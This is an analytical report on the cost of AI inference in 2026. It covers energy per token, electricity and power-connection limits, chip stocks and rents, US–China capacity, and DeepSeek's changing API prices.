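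In June 2026, an unnamed insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity, but gave no figures. Measurements of energy per token make it possible to check the claim.

Litowitz and colleagues, citing Epoch AI, give a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on the size of the model. A million output tokens would therefore take 0.1 to 2 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.8 to 16 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At their middle estimate of 0.0005 watt-hours per token, the electricity costs 4 cents.

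Averages like these hide large differences between requests. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) split the energy of a request into a fixed part, mostly for reading the prompt, and a part that grows with every token of the answer. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on an H200 with 16 requests at once and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. The batch used 1,190 joules with answers of 10 tokens and 5,930 joules with answers of 512 tokens. Each extra output token therefore took about 0.6 joules, while reading the prompts took at most 0.02 joules per prompt token. Total energy rose fivefold as the answers got longer, but energy per output token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72.

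Very long answers can reverse this. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that on the newer B200, models wrote about ten times as many tokens when reasoning as when chatting, an average of 6,988 against 717. The longer answers filled the chips' memory, which forced smaller batches and raised the energy per token, so a reasoning answer uses more than ten times the electricity of a chat answer.

The electricity used per token also depends on the chip. Nvidia says the GB300 does up to 25 times as much work per watt on DeepSeek V4 Pro as the H100's generation, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. Energy figures from older chips will therefore overstate what a modern data centre uses per token.

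The benchmark of V4 Pro gives a more direct estimate. A GB300 costs $2.31 an hour. At 66 tokens a second for each user, it serves tokens at $0.065 per million, so it must be serving about 35 million an hour. It uses 16 cents of electricity an hour, or 0.45 cents per million tokens. Splitting that between input and output as before gives about 0.4 cents per million input tokens and 1 cent per million output tokens. At 120 tokens a second, the electricity for a million output tokens costs nearly 3 cents, and it stays below 5 cents even at the 14 cents per kilowatt-hour in the A800 example.

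DeepSeek's output price has never been near that. Its off-peak output price was $1.98 in September. The June price was lower, at about 33 cents if output rose by the same factor as off-peak cached input, which went up about sixfold between June and September. That is twice the top of Epoch AI's range and more than ten times the estimate for V4 Pro on a GB300. Huawei's chips may use more electricity for the same work, but they would have to use about ten times as much for the remark to be true of output.

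Cached input comes closer. After the May cut, DeepSeek charged 0.025 yuan, about a third of a cent, for a million cached input tokens on V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* describes a test of serving cost that replays real coding sessions, in which most of each request comes from the cache. In the cheapest setting, with about 1,000 sessions at once, SemiAnalysis measured a cost of 0.8 cents per million tokens on the GB300, including about 0.06 cents for electricity.

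The June price of cached input was perhaps six times the cost of electricity, but less than half the average serving cost of 0.8 cents in that test. That average includes fresh input and output, which cost more to serve than cached tokens, so the price of cached tokens may have roughly covered the cost of serving them. The insider was probably right that some of DeepSeek's prices had very little room left to fall, but wrong about which cost they were approaching.

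### What moves the cost most

If a seller runs V4 Pro on GB300 chips at 120 tokens a second and the chips are busy half the time, the benchmark cost of $0.165 per million tokens doubles to $0.33. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time by half. For speed, it uses the nearest measured values, 66 and 173 tokens a second, which are about 45% lower and higher.

| What changes | Down by half | Up by half |
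|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost of the chip, or its rent (from $2.31) | $0.17 | $0.50 |
| Utilisation (from 50%) | $0.66 | $0.22 |
| Speed for each user (from 120 tokens a second) | $0.13 | $1.43 |
| Electricity price (from 8 cents per kilowatt-hour) | $0.32 | $0.34 |

Serving tokens more slowly saves the seller about 20 cents per million, while speeding up by a similar proportion adds more than a dollar. This is consistent with OpenAI charging three times as much for its fastest setting. Cost is proportional to rent, so the 40% rise in H100 rents up to May 2026 would by itself have raised a renter's cost by 40%. A seller could offset that by raising utilisation from 50% to 70%.

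The price of electricity would have to rise from 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to about $1.24 to hurt a provider as much as losing half its customers would.

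## Whether electricity supply limits how much inference can be sold

Electricity makes up only 7 to 9% of what a modern chip costs a large owner, so a seller can absorb a steep rise in electricity prices. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern United States were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres.

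An operator that can't get a power connection can't sell any inference, however low the electricity tariff. The price of electricity is therefore a poor guide to whether power limits inference. That depends on how many megawatts companies can get, how soon they can get them, and how many tokens each megawatt produces.

### From a megawatt to tokens

If a GB200 or GB300 chip takes 2 kilowatts, counting everything needed to run it, a megawatt runs 500 of them. Planners may have to allow for fewer. Epoch AI estimates a whole site's peak demand by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, which would put a GB200 at 3 kilowatts, or about 330 chips per megawatt. By the same method, all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at once, roughly New York State's peak demand.

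Each new generation of chip draws more power. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives the hourly cost of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip and its output per megawatt. These figures imply that a megawatt runs about 300 of the chips, at about 3.4 kilowatts each.

Based on the DeepSeek V4 Pro benchmark, a megawatt of GB300s would serve nearly 18 billion tokens an hour at 66 tokens a second for each user, 7 billion at 120 and 1.6 billion at 173. A seller short of power can get eleven times as many tokens from the same connection by slowing its answers from 173 to 66 tokens a second.

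Tokens per megawatt have also risen enormously from one generation to the next. For Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a firm that tests AI models and hardware replayed recorded sessions of coding agents on several kinds of chip. It raised the number of simultaneous agents until the answers became too slow. In the most lenient test, each agent had to get about 20 tokens a second and nearly always a first token within ten seconds. Vaughan (2026), in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, gives the results per megawatt:

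| Chip | Agents served at once per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (same generation as the H100) | 2,594 |
| AMD MI355X | 3,551 |
| Nvidia B300 (eight chips in a server) | 21,053 |
| Nvidia GB300 (72 linked chips in a rack) | 61,354 |

Per megawatt, the GB300 served 24 times as many agents as the H200 and three times as many as the B300, a chip of the same generation. Nvidia tuned the software for its two newer systems, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and the AMD chip itself, so some of the gap comes from tuning. Artificial Analysis also counts only the power the accelerators draw. A real site also needs power for cooling and networks, so it would serve fewer agents per megawatt.

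Better circuits explain only a small part of this. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which roughly doubles its efficiency every two years. The rest must come from memory, faster links between chips, and software. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that work per watt on DeepSeek V4 improved by up to five times in one month on the same chips.

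Claims about how many more tokens per megawatt Vera Rubin produces than Blackwell range from twofold to thirtyfold. CoreWeave measured ten times as many on Rubin as on the GB200, but Ibarra and colleagues note that the GB200 was running 2025 software. Against a GB300 with software from July 2026, they find that Rubin produces about twice as many at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user and about four times as many at 200. NVIDIA claims a thirtyfold gain, measured at 160 tokens a second on coding sessions, and SemiAnalysis had yet to review that result. A GB300 rack can serve only a few dozen conversations at such speeds, so almost any successor would compare well. For ordinary chat speeds, a twofold gain is the better planning assumption.

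A company limited to a 100-megawatt connection, with a data center full of H200s, could serve many times more agents without more electricity by replacing those chips with GB200s. The new chips would cost about $27 million per megawatt at SemiAnalysis's price of $54,000 each.

### What a megawatt is worth

A chip that rents for $6 an hour and draws 2 kilowatts would bring in $3 for every kilowatt-hour it uses, while that electricity costs about 8 cents. An H100 that rents for $2.82 an hour and draws 1.2 kilowatts brings in $2.35 per kilowatt-hour.

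A company that already owns the chips loses nearly all of this income if they stand idle for lack of power, because it has to pay for them either way. A company that hasn't bought them yet loses only the profit it would have made. A GB300 costs a very large owner $2.31 an hour to own and run, so at a rent of $6 an hour the lost profit is $3.69 an hour, or about $1.85 per kilowatt-hour on top of the tariff.

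Selling tokens brings in revenue of the same order. DeepSeek's off-peak prices from September work out to about 81 cents per million tokens for V4 Pro, assuming 8,000-token prompts, 1,000-token answers and no cached input. The table applies that price to a megawatt of GB300s that are busy half the time.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens sold per hour (billions) | Revenue per hour | Revenue per kilowatt-hour |
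|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 8.9 | $7,200 | $7.20 |
| 120 | 3.5 | $2,800 | $2.80 |
| 173 | 0.8 | $650 | $0.65 |

The electricity costs at most $80 an hour in every row. The last row probably understates the revenue, since sellers usually charge more for fast answers.

Because each kilowatt-hour brings in so much revenue, getting expensive electricity soon is better than waiting for cheap electricity. Suppose a company can generate its own power from gas at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 12 cents above the grid tariff. The extra cost for one megawatt is about $1 million a year. If the turbines let 500 chips start work six months earlier at $6 an hour each, the chips bring in $13 million in that time, enough to cover the extra cost for twelve years.

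xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis. In a presentation for the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for American data centres. Some of these are only proposals. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* adds that satellite tracking finds many of them at an early stage. AI data centres also change their power draw quickly and by large amounts, which gas plants handle badly, so operators need batteries on site as well.

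Companies in the United States mostly haven't moved their AI data centres to remote places where power is plentiful. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the country, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf. China has moved further towards remote locations, with large sites in Inner Mongolia.

A cheaper way for data centres to get more power is to use less when the grid is busiest. Grids are strained for only a few peak hours a year and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if American data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the grid could free up 76 gigawatts. That cut equals switching off completely for 22 hours, so the megawatt that earns $3,000 an hour would lose about $66,000 of its $26 million a year. Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be doing this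 if it were easy. The grid's peak hours may also be the busiest hours for a seller of tokens.

### Waiting for a connection

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA. Data centres that specialise in AI used 50% more (Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). The IEA expects electricity use to double by 2030 for all data centres and triple for those that specialise in AI.

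The equipment that brings power to a site is not arriving fast enough to meet demand. The IEA estimates that building a transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years (cited in Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, The Straits Times, Singapore). Kahn's newsletter article *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of* puts the average wait for a standard transformer at 128 weeks. The IEA also reports tighter supplies of gas turbines, so generating power on site doesn't entirely avoid these delays.

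More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That figure greatly overstates the demand from AI because it includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries that would supply power, as well as data centres that would use it. The IEA thinks up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects could connect if grid operators used their existing lines better and offered more flexible terms.

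Announced data centres are also a poor guide to future demand. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, calls an announcement "a claim on power, land, equipment, cooling, interconnection, and political permission". Developers lose little by announcing more data centres than they will build, so some of the stalled projects would never have opened anyway.

### Whether power has delayed capacity

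There is direct testimony that electricity supply has limited how much inference can be sold. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said on a podcast in November 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, and that its shortage of finished buildings close to power was worse than its shortage of chips. Yew and Wen report that OpenAI has told the US government that the country can't keep its lead in AI if an "electron gap" with China persists. OpenAI has a reason to emphasize the problem because it wants faster approval of new power plants, but Nadella was admitting to a problem in his own company.

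Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and plan to spend 75% more in 2026. Yet Kauf says that the IEA's central forecast for data-centre demand in 2030 has stayed close to the one it made in 2025, because bottlenecks limit near-term growth. Her list of bottlenecks includes memory chips and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory) as well as turbines, transformers and grid connections. The forecast is therefore further evidence that physical bottlenecks are slowing construction, but it does not show that electricity is the cause.

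The strongest evidence against a hard limit from electricity supply is that companies keep buying AI chips. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Because the chips have also become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, the electrical power needed to run each quarter's chips has grown more slowly, at about 1.8-fold a year.

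Buyers would be unlikely to keep increasing their orders at that pace if most of the last batch were still in a warehouse. But the sales figures don't measure how many chips are running, so delays of some months are still possible.

Individual sites have grown just as fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Ostrovsky expects that American supply will "probably" keep up, because companies that can pay for the chips can also pay for the power. They can afford it, but no payment gets a transmission line built in a year, so the argument is weaker on timing. On the evidence so far, the lack of power has delayed individual sites and pushed companies towards gas, but it hasn't stopped total capacity from growing quickly.

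### The United States and China

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to Yew and Wen. Its current five-year plan adds 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, or 300 a year, while the US Energy Information Administration put American additions in 2025 at about 53 gigawatts. Two thirds of the Chinese growth should come from renewable sources, many of which produce power only part of the time, so the gap in usable power is smaller than the gap in capacity, though still wide. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, told her followers after a tour of Chinese AI centres that people there considered energy a "solved problem".

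China's inference needs very little of the country's electricity. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Global Times), says that a new Chinese cluster of 100,000 accelerators could cover 5 to 10% of the country's demand for tokens. If each accelerator draws 1.5 kilowatts, about as much as Huawei's do, the ten to twenty clusters needed to meet all of that demand would draw 1.5 to 3 gigawatts. China generates about 1,200 gigawatts on average. Li's estimate comes from state media, but it could be off by a wide margin without changing the conclusion.

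Plentiful power has not given China more AI capacity than the United States. The United States will have 56 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds by the end of 2026, and China has a little over 24, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and chip sales that the campus has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026), so the site hasn't grown faster than the big American ones. China has the power but lacks advanced chips, which American export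 controls restrict.

Measured in H100 equivalents per megawatt, Huawei's chips use about 2.6 times as much electricity as Nvidia's Blackwell chips for the same computing. Horinger runs the equivalent of 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. Cottier and Bye count a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, so the 500 Blackwells that a megawatt can run equal 1,250 H100s.

A second estimate is slightly lower. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 chips, each with about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, according to SemiAnalysis, so it does about 1.8 times the work of a 72-chip Nvidia rack. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* puts the consumption of 42 such systems at about 23 megawatts, or nearly 550 kilowatts each, which is 3.8 times what the Nvidia rack draws. The Huawei system therefore uses about 2.1 times as much electricity for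 the same work.

Chinese operators would have to pay between 3 and 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to match the electricity bill of an American operator paying 8 cents. They pay more than that, even with subsidies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which brought the price down to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour.

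| Electricity for one hour of a GB300's work | Energy used | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2 kWh | 16 cents |
| Huawei chips at 5.6 cents | 4.2 to 5.2 kWh | 24 to 29 cents |
| Huawei chips at 11.2 cents, if the subsidy halves the bill | 4.2 to 5.2 kWh | 47 to 58 cents |

The subsidised tariff doesn't quite make up for the less efficient chips, but the shortfall is only 8 to 13 cents an hour, or 3 to 6% of what a GB300 costs to own and run. This comparison uses arithmetic speed, but Tech Buzz China notes that Huawei is more competitive at serving models, where memory often limits speed. The extra electricity per token may therefore be smaller than the comparison suggests. That electricity is a minor cost next to the chips, and China has spare power.

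### How a shortage of power would look

If power were scarcer than chips, landlords would charge several times what they seem to charge now for space with a power connection. If GB300s rent for $6 an hour, a company with no chips yet could afford to pay about $1.90 per kilowatt-hour for power and a place to use it. CloudRift's estimates of electricity and colocation costs for a B200 total 76 cents an hour, or about 38 cents per kilowatt-hour at 2 kilowatts. Those estimates are for small customers, however, and sites of 100 megawatts or more may already cost more.

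Rents for older chips are another test of whether electricity limits supply. H100 rents rose steeply up to May 2026, whereas they would have fallen relative to Blackwell rents if operators had been unplugging H100s to free power for newer chips.

If power were scarcer than chips, customers would postpone deliveries from chip makers or resell chips still in their boxes, and the price of uninstalled chips would drop while the rent for running ones stayed high. Nadella's unplugged chips were a sign of this in late 2025, but only at one company. Evidence that power limits the whole industry more than chips do would require several of the largest buyers to have this problem at once, for longer than it takes to finish a building.

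## Whether the number of chips moves token prices

Power shortages have delayed individual sites, but buyers have kept ordering more chips every quarter, so the scarcity view now depends mainly on chips. The number of chips can affect token prices by changing chip rents, and so the costs of every seller that rents its machines. It also limits how many customers a sold-out seller can serve, which affects how much that seller can charge.

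### Memory, packaging and export rules

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators but don't make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the two. All three steps need specialised factories that take a year or more to build or expand, and the step with the least capacity limits how many chips are finished.

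Memory matters most for inference, because chips spend most of decode waiting for data from memory. An H100 carries 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a B300 carries 288 GB, so each B300 uses 3.6 times as much of the world's HBM output as an H100.

US export rules bar Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China, which has helped Huawei's sales. But separate curbs on chipmaking equipment limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can make, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026).

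China is therefore shorter of chips than the United States. A Chinese government institute estimated that demand for AI computing in the first quarter of 2026 was 417% higher than a year earlier, while usable supply was only 128% higher, according to 雷达财经's *DeepSeek涨价，“价格屠夫”梁文锋“收刀”* (2026). If supply had matched demand a year earlier, it would now cover about 44% of demand. The demand figure is less certain than the supply figure because nobody can directly observe requests that customers never made.

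### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same arithmetic. The estimate dates from 8 January 2026, and the hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's figure for whole sites is 30 gigawatts, and the lower figure probably leaves out servers, cooling and spare capacity.

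Epoch AI built the estimate from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, the estimate counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei but leaves out smaller designers. Old chips that have failed or gone out of use make little difference to the estimate, because the stock is growing so fast that most of it shipped in the last two years.

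The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). If it kept growing 2.7- to 3.3-fold a year, it reached 35 to 40 million H100 equivalents by November 2026. OpenAI's capacity grew faster, about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

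Most of these chips never reach the short-term rental market. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They use much of it for their own products or lease it out for years at a time, so the widely reported rents come from the small share of chips that is left.

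Token volume has grown much faster than the number of chips. According to 雷达财经, Chinese companies processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, a 1,400-fold rise. If China's stock of computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, it grew about 11-fold over those two years, and each unit served roughly 130 times as many tokens at the end as at the start. Much of that increase must come from chips that moved from training to inference, from smaller models and from cached input, which counts as tokens but takes hardly any computation. A forecast of token prices based on chip numbers alone would have missed nearly all of the increase in token supply.

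### Rents up, token prices down

By October 2026 an H100 cost about 35% more to rent than in January, and a B200 about 120% more. By then, Silicon Data's token index had fallen 54% from its late-May peak. Ramp's index, which covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48% from its late-February peak of $1.22 per million tokens, as Phillips reported. By 21 November Silicon Data's index was down to $0.65, 69% below its peak, according to the company's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*.

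A seller that rented B200s month by month and sold tokens at the average price would have needed each chip to serve 4.8 times as many tokens to keep the same margin, or 2.9 times as many on H100s. Phillips concluded in November that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge by a growing amount. That conclusion follows only if output per chip rose by less than these multiples, and neither price index measures output per chip.

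The periods also don't match. One-year H100 rents had already risen 40% by May, when the Silicon Data index was still climbing to its peak. Rents and token prices rose together in the spring and diverged only in the summer.

#### Fewer chip-seconds per token

Software that gets more tokens out of each chip-hour can lower token prices and raise chip rents at the same time, as defenders of the scarcity view argue. Consistent with this, rent for the B200, which gains most from recent software, rose more than three times as much as rent for the H100. In Ornn's September figures, the B200 still served tokens more cheaply than the H100 on the two models Ornn compared.

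H100 rents fell by nearly 40% relative to B200 rents, which a power shortage could also explain. But operators would hardly pay 35% more to rent H100s if they were unplugging them to save power.

#### Long contracts

A rent index tracks the rent on new contracts, but most large sellers pay rents they agreed earlier. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects what data centre builders earn per megawatt under contracts of different lengths. At 500 chips per megawatt, these figures convert to the following rents.

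| Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40 million | about $9.10 |
| SpaceX to Anthropic and Google, 90 days' notice after an initial period (HSBC estimate) | $22 to $50 million | $5.00 to $11.40 |
| IREN, three years | over $20 million | over $4.60 |
| IREN to Nvidia, five years | $18.2 to $18.7 million | $4.20 to $4.30 |
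| Nscale, average, five years | $13.45 million | $3.10 |
| IREN to Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | $2.20 |

Construction costs spread over five years come to between $8.6 and $11.4 million per megawatt per year, or $2.00 to $2.60 per chip-hour. By that estimate, Microsoft pays IREN about what the machines cost, with no scarcity rent, while CoreWeave's short-term customers pay four times as much for similar chips. Some of the gap may reflect when each contract was signed and what it includes. Even so, the rise in rents during 2026 would barely have affected a seller with a portfolio of five-year leases.

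#### Cheaper models and more cached input

Silicon Data's index weights each model's price by how much customers use it, so the move towards cheaper models and cached input lowers the index even when no seller changes a price.

Caching has a large effect on the average price of tokens. For example, an agent might read 300 tokens for every one it writes, using a model priced at $5 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. If 90% of the agent's input comes from the cache, the average price is $1.03 per million tokens. At 95% it is $0.81, which is 22% lower with the same list prices. The seller's costs also fall.

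Ramp's index excludes open-weight models, so a move towards them can't explain its 48% fall, but price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic can. At 90% caching, running the same agent cost 37% less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, and 69% less on GPT-6.1 Sol than on GPT-5.6 Sol. The index's fall lies between these two figures, so no other cause is needed to explain it, though a shift towards cached input probably contributed.

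#### Thinner margins

Some price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna, were too large and sudden for engineering to explain. No public figures show how much of the fall in the two indexes came from lower margins, but a laboratory with a 70% gross margin can absorb a large price cut even while rents rise.

Chip rents also rise and fall with demand for training. In November, Elon Musk said rents for SpaceX's large training clusters were still rising while the company was cutting the price of small ones. A laboratory rushing to train its next model can push up the price of chips that other sellers use for inference, even when the inference market is slack.

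### DeepSeek's prices in 2026

When DeepSeek launched V4 in April, it said the Pro version would cost up to 12 times as much as the Flash version because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Reuters. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped large systems of linked Ascend 950 chips in quantity in the second half of the year.

The table gives the main prices in yuan per million tokens. The last column applies the agent's mix, with 90% of the input cached, to each price list.

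| Date (2026) and model | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Average for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April, V4-Pro at launch | 1 | 12 | 24 | 2.17 |
| 26 April, V4-Pro on promotion | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | 0.34 |
| 17 August, V4-Pro off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.63 |
| 17 August, V4-Pro peak | 0.30 | 9 | 27 | 1.26 |
| 10 September, V4.1-Flash off-peak | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 10 September, V4.1-Flash peak | 0.04 | 2 | 8 | 0.26 |

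The prices up to August come from 雷达财经, and TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) gives the same August figures. The September prices come from 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*. The cached price at launch follows from DeepSeek's statement that it had cut this price to a tenth.

#### The April cut

Two days after launch, DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price by 75%, and in late May it made the discount permanent. It didn't say whether Huawei had delivered more chips, but the cut came months before the promised Ascend systems, so a larger supply of them probably wasn't the cause. A more likely explanation is that DeepSeek had underestimated how many customers its chips could handle, which fits Liang's reported remark that the company had set a model's price high for fear of too much demand.

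#### The August rise

Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that DeepSeek told customers by email in late June that it would double its prices during Beijing office hours, for "better distribution of resources" and a more stable service. The base output price would stay at 6 yuan. DIGITIMES expected the change in mid-July, with the finished version of V4.

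By the time it came into force, demand had jumped. On OpenRouter, weekly use of V4-Flash rose from 7.2 trillion tokens in the last week of July to 11.2 trillion two weeks later. On 4 August the coding tool OpenCode warned of errors because V4-Flash was short of capacity, and users found DeepSeek's own service almost unusable that morning. Two days later, TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026) reported DeepSeek's warning of a substantial price rise, which took effect on 17 August.

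This is one of the clearest cases of limited chip capacity raising token prices. The new price came 13 days after the outage. Other Chinese laboratories were taking similar steps. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions after its Kimi K3 model became popular, to keep its chips available for existing subscribers.

Capacity best explains one part of the rise, the doubling of the price between night and day, but a shortage in office hours doesn't explain why the night price rose too. An agent's average off-peak price rose 84%, from 0.34 to 0.63 yuan, at hours when DeepSeek should have had machines to spare. If it was training models on them at night, selling tokens then still left less capacity for training. DeepSeek may also have wanted more profit. Morgan Stanley, quoted by 雷达财经, argued that low prices reduce the margins that fund the next generation of models, and by September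 the press was reporting that DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares.

#### The September cut and prices since

Three weeks later DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, which was cheaper at every hour. Off-peak prices fell by 60% for cached input, a third for fresh input and 11% for output. DeepSeek (2026) credited a more efficient design that let it serve more users at lower cost. The new model's cache needs a quarter as much HBM, so each chip can hold far more conversations, which for a company short of memory has much the same effect as adding chips.

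Smaller sellers gain less from the new model's design. Its files take up about 510 GB, three times as much as V4-Flash's, so a host needs a server with eight chips instead of two, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). Sellers with enough traffic to fill the server save chips, but the others have a higher entry cost.

DeepSeek had planned to move all V4-Pro traffic to V4.1-Flash on 14 September, but dropped the plan beforehand. In mid-October V4-Pro still cost the same as in August, $0.66 for fresh input and $1.98 for output off-peak, while V4.1-Flash cost $0.15 and $0.60. By then DeepSeek was offering cheaper tokens through a redesigned small model, but the sharp fall in V4-Pro's price that it had tied to the Ascend 950 had not happened.

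### November's fall in rents

A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for data centres abroad to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips overseas that they couldn't buy at home. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers of Nvidia chips went further than the rule and told rental companies they would supply none if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. Thousands of B300 chips meant for such customers went up for sale, and Asian data centres began seeking American buyers.

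The rule made the two markets diverge, and chips became scarcer in China. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million on 9 November, ten days before the rule took effect but after Nvidia had begun to cap its partners' Chinese business.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported an oversupply of chips elsewhere, with multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips falling 30 to 40% in a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026). SpaceX cut the rent of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026).

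#### Short-term rents fell much less

阮 (2026), writing in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, checked the reports against Ornn's index of short-term rents in *英伟达算力芯片长期合约面临价格回落 虚实几何？*. Over the month to early December, rents had fallen about 2% for the B200 and nearly 11% for the B300, but had risen 8% for the H200. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) also found rents moving in different directions in the last week of November.

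This suggests that the rule hit the B300 in particular, because those were the chips left without Chinese tenants. A general glut seems unlikely, since it would have lowered H200 rents too, especially with Anthropic about to hand back 50,000 of those chips. The price estimates also differ by more than the market moved. Silicon Data put the B200 at $6.94 an hour on 21 November, and EconoTimes put it at $9.52 a week later, 37% higher.

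#### Dearer credit and unfinished buildings

The displaced chips look too few to cut long-term rents by a third. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses public customs statistics to trace at least $11 billion of restricted trade in 2026. At $54,000 a chip, that buys about 200,000 Blackwells, or half a million H100 equivalents. This is 1–2% of the world's stock, which grows by that much in less than a week. In the two-seller example from the scarcity view, 1.5% more capacity lowers the price by 1.5%. Even if usage barely responded to price, with a 1% price cut bringing in only 0.1% more tokens, the same increase in capacity would lower the price by about 15%.

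Much of the fall must have other causes. 财联社 suggests two possible causes, more expensive borrowing and delays in building data centres. Customers usually need financing to sign a five-year lease, and they can't install the chips until their building is ready. Both problems reduce demand for long leases but barely affect short-term rents, which matches the data. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have put loans on hold for projects with Chinese tenants, so the credit squeeze is partly a result of the rule.

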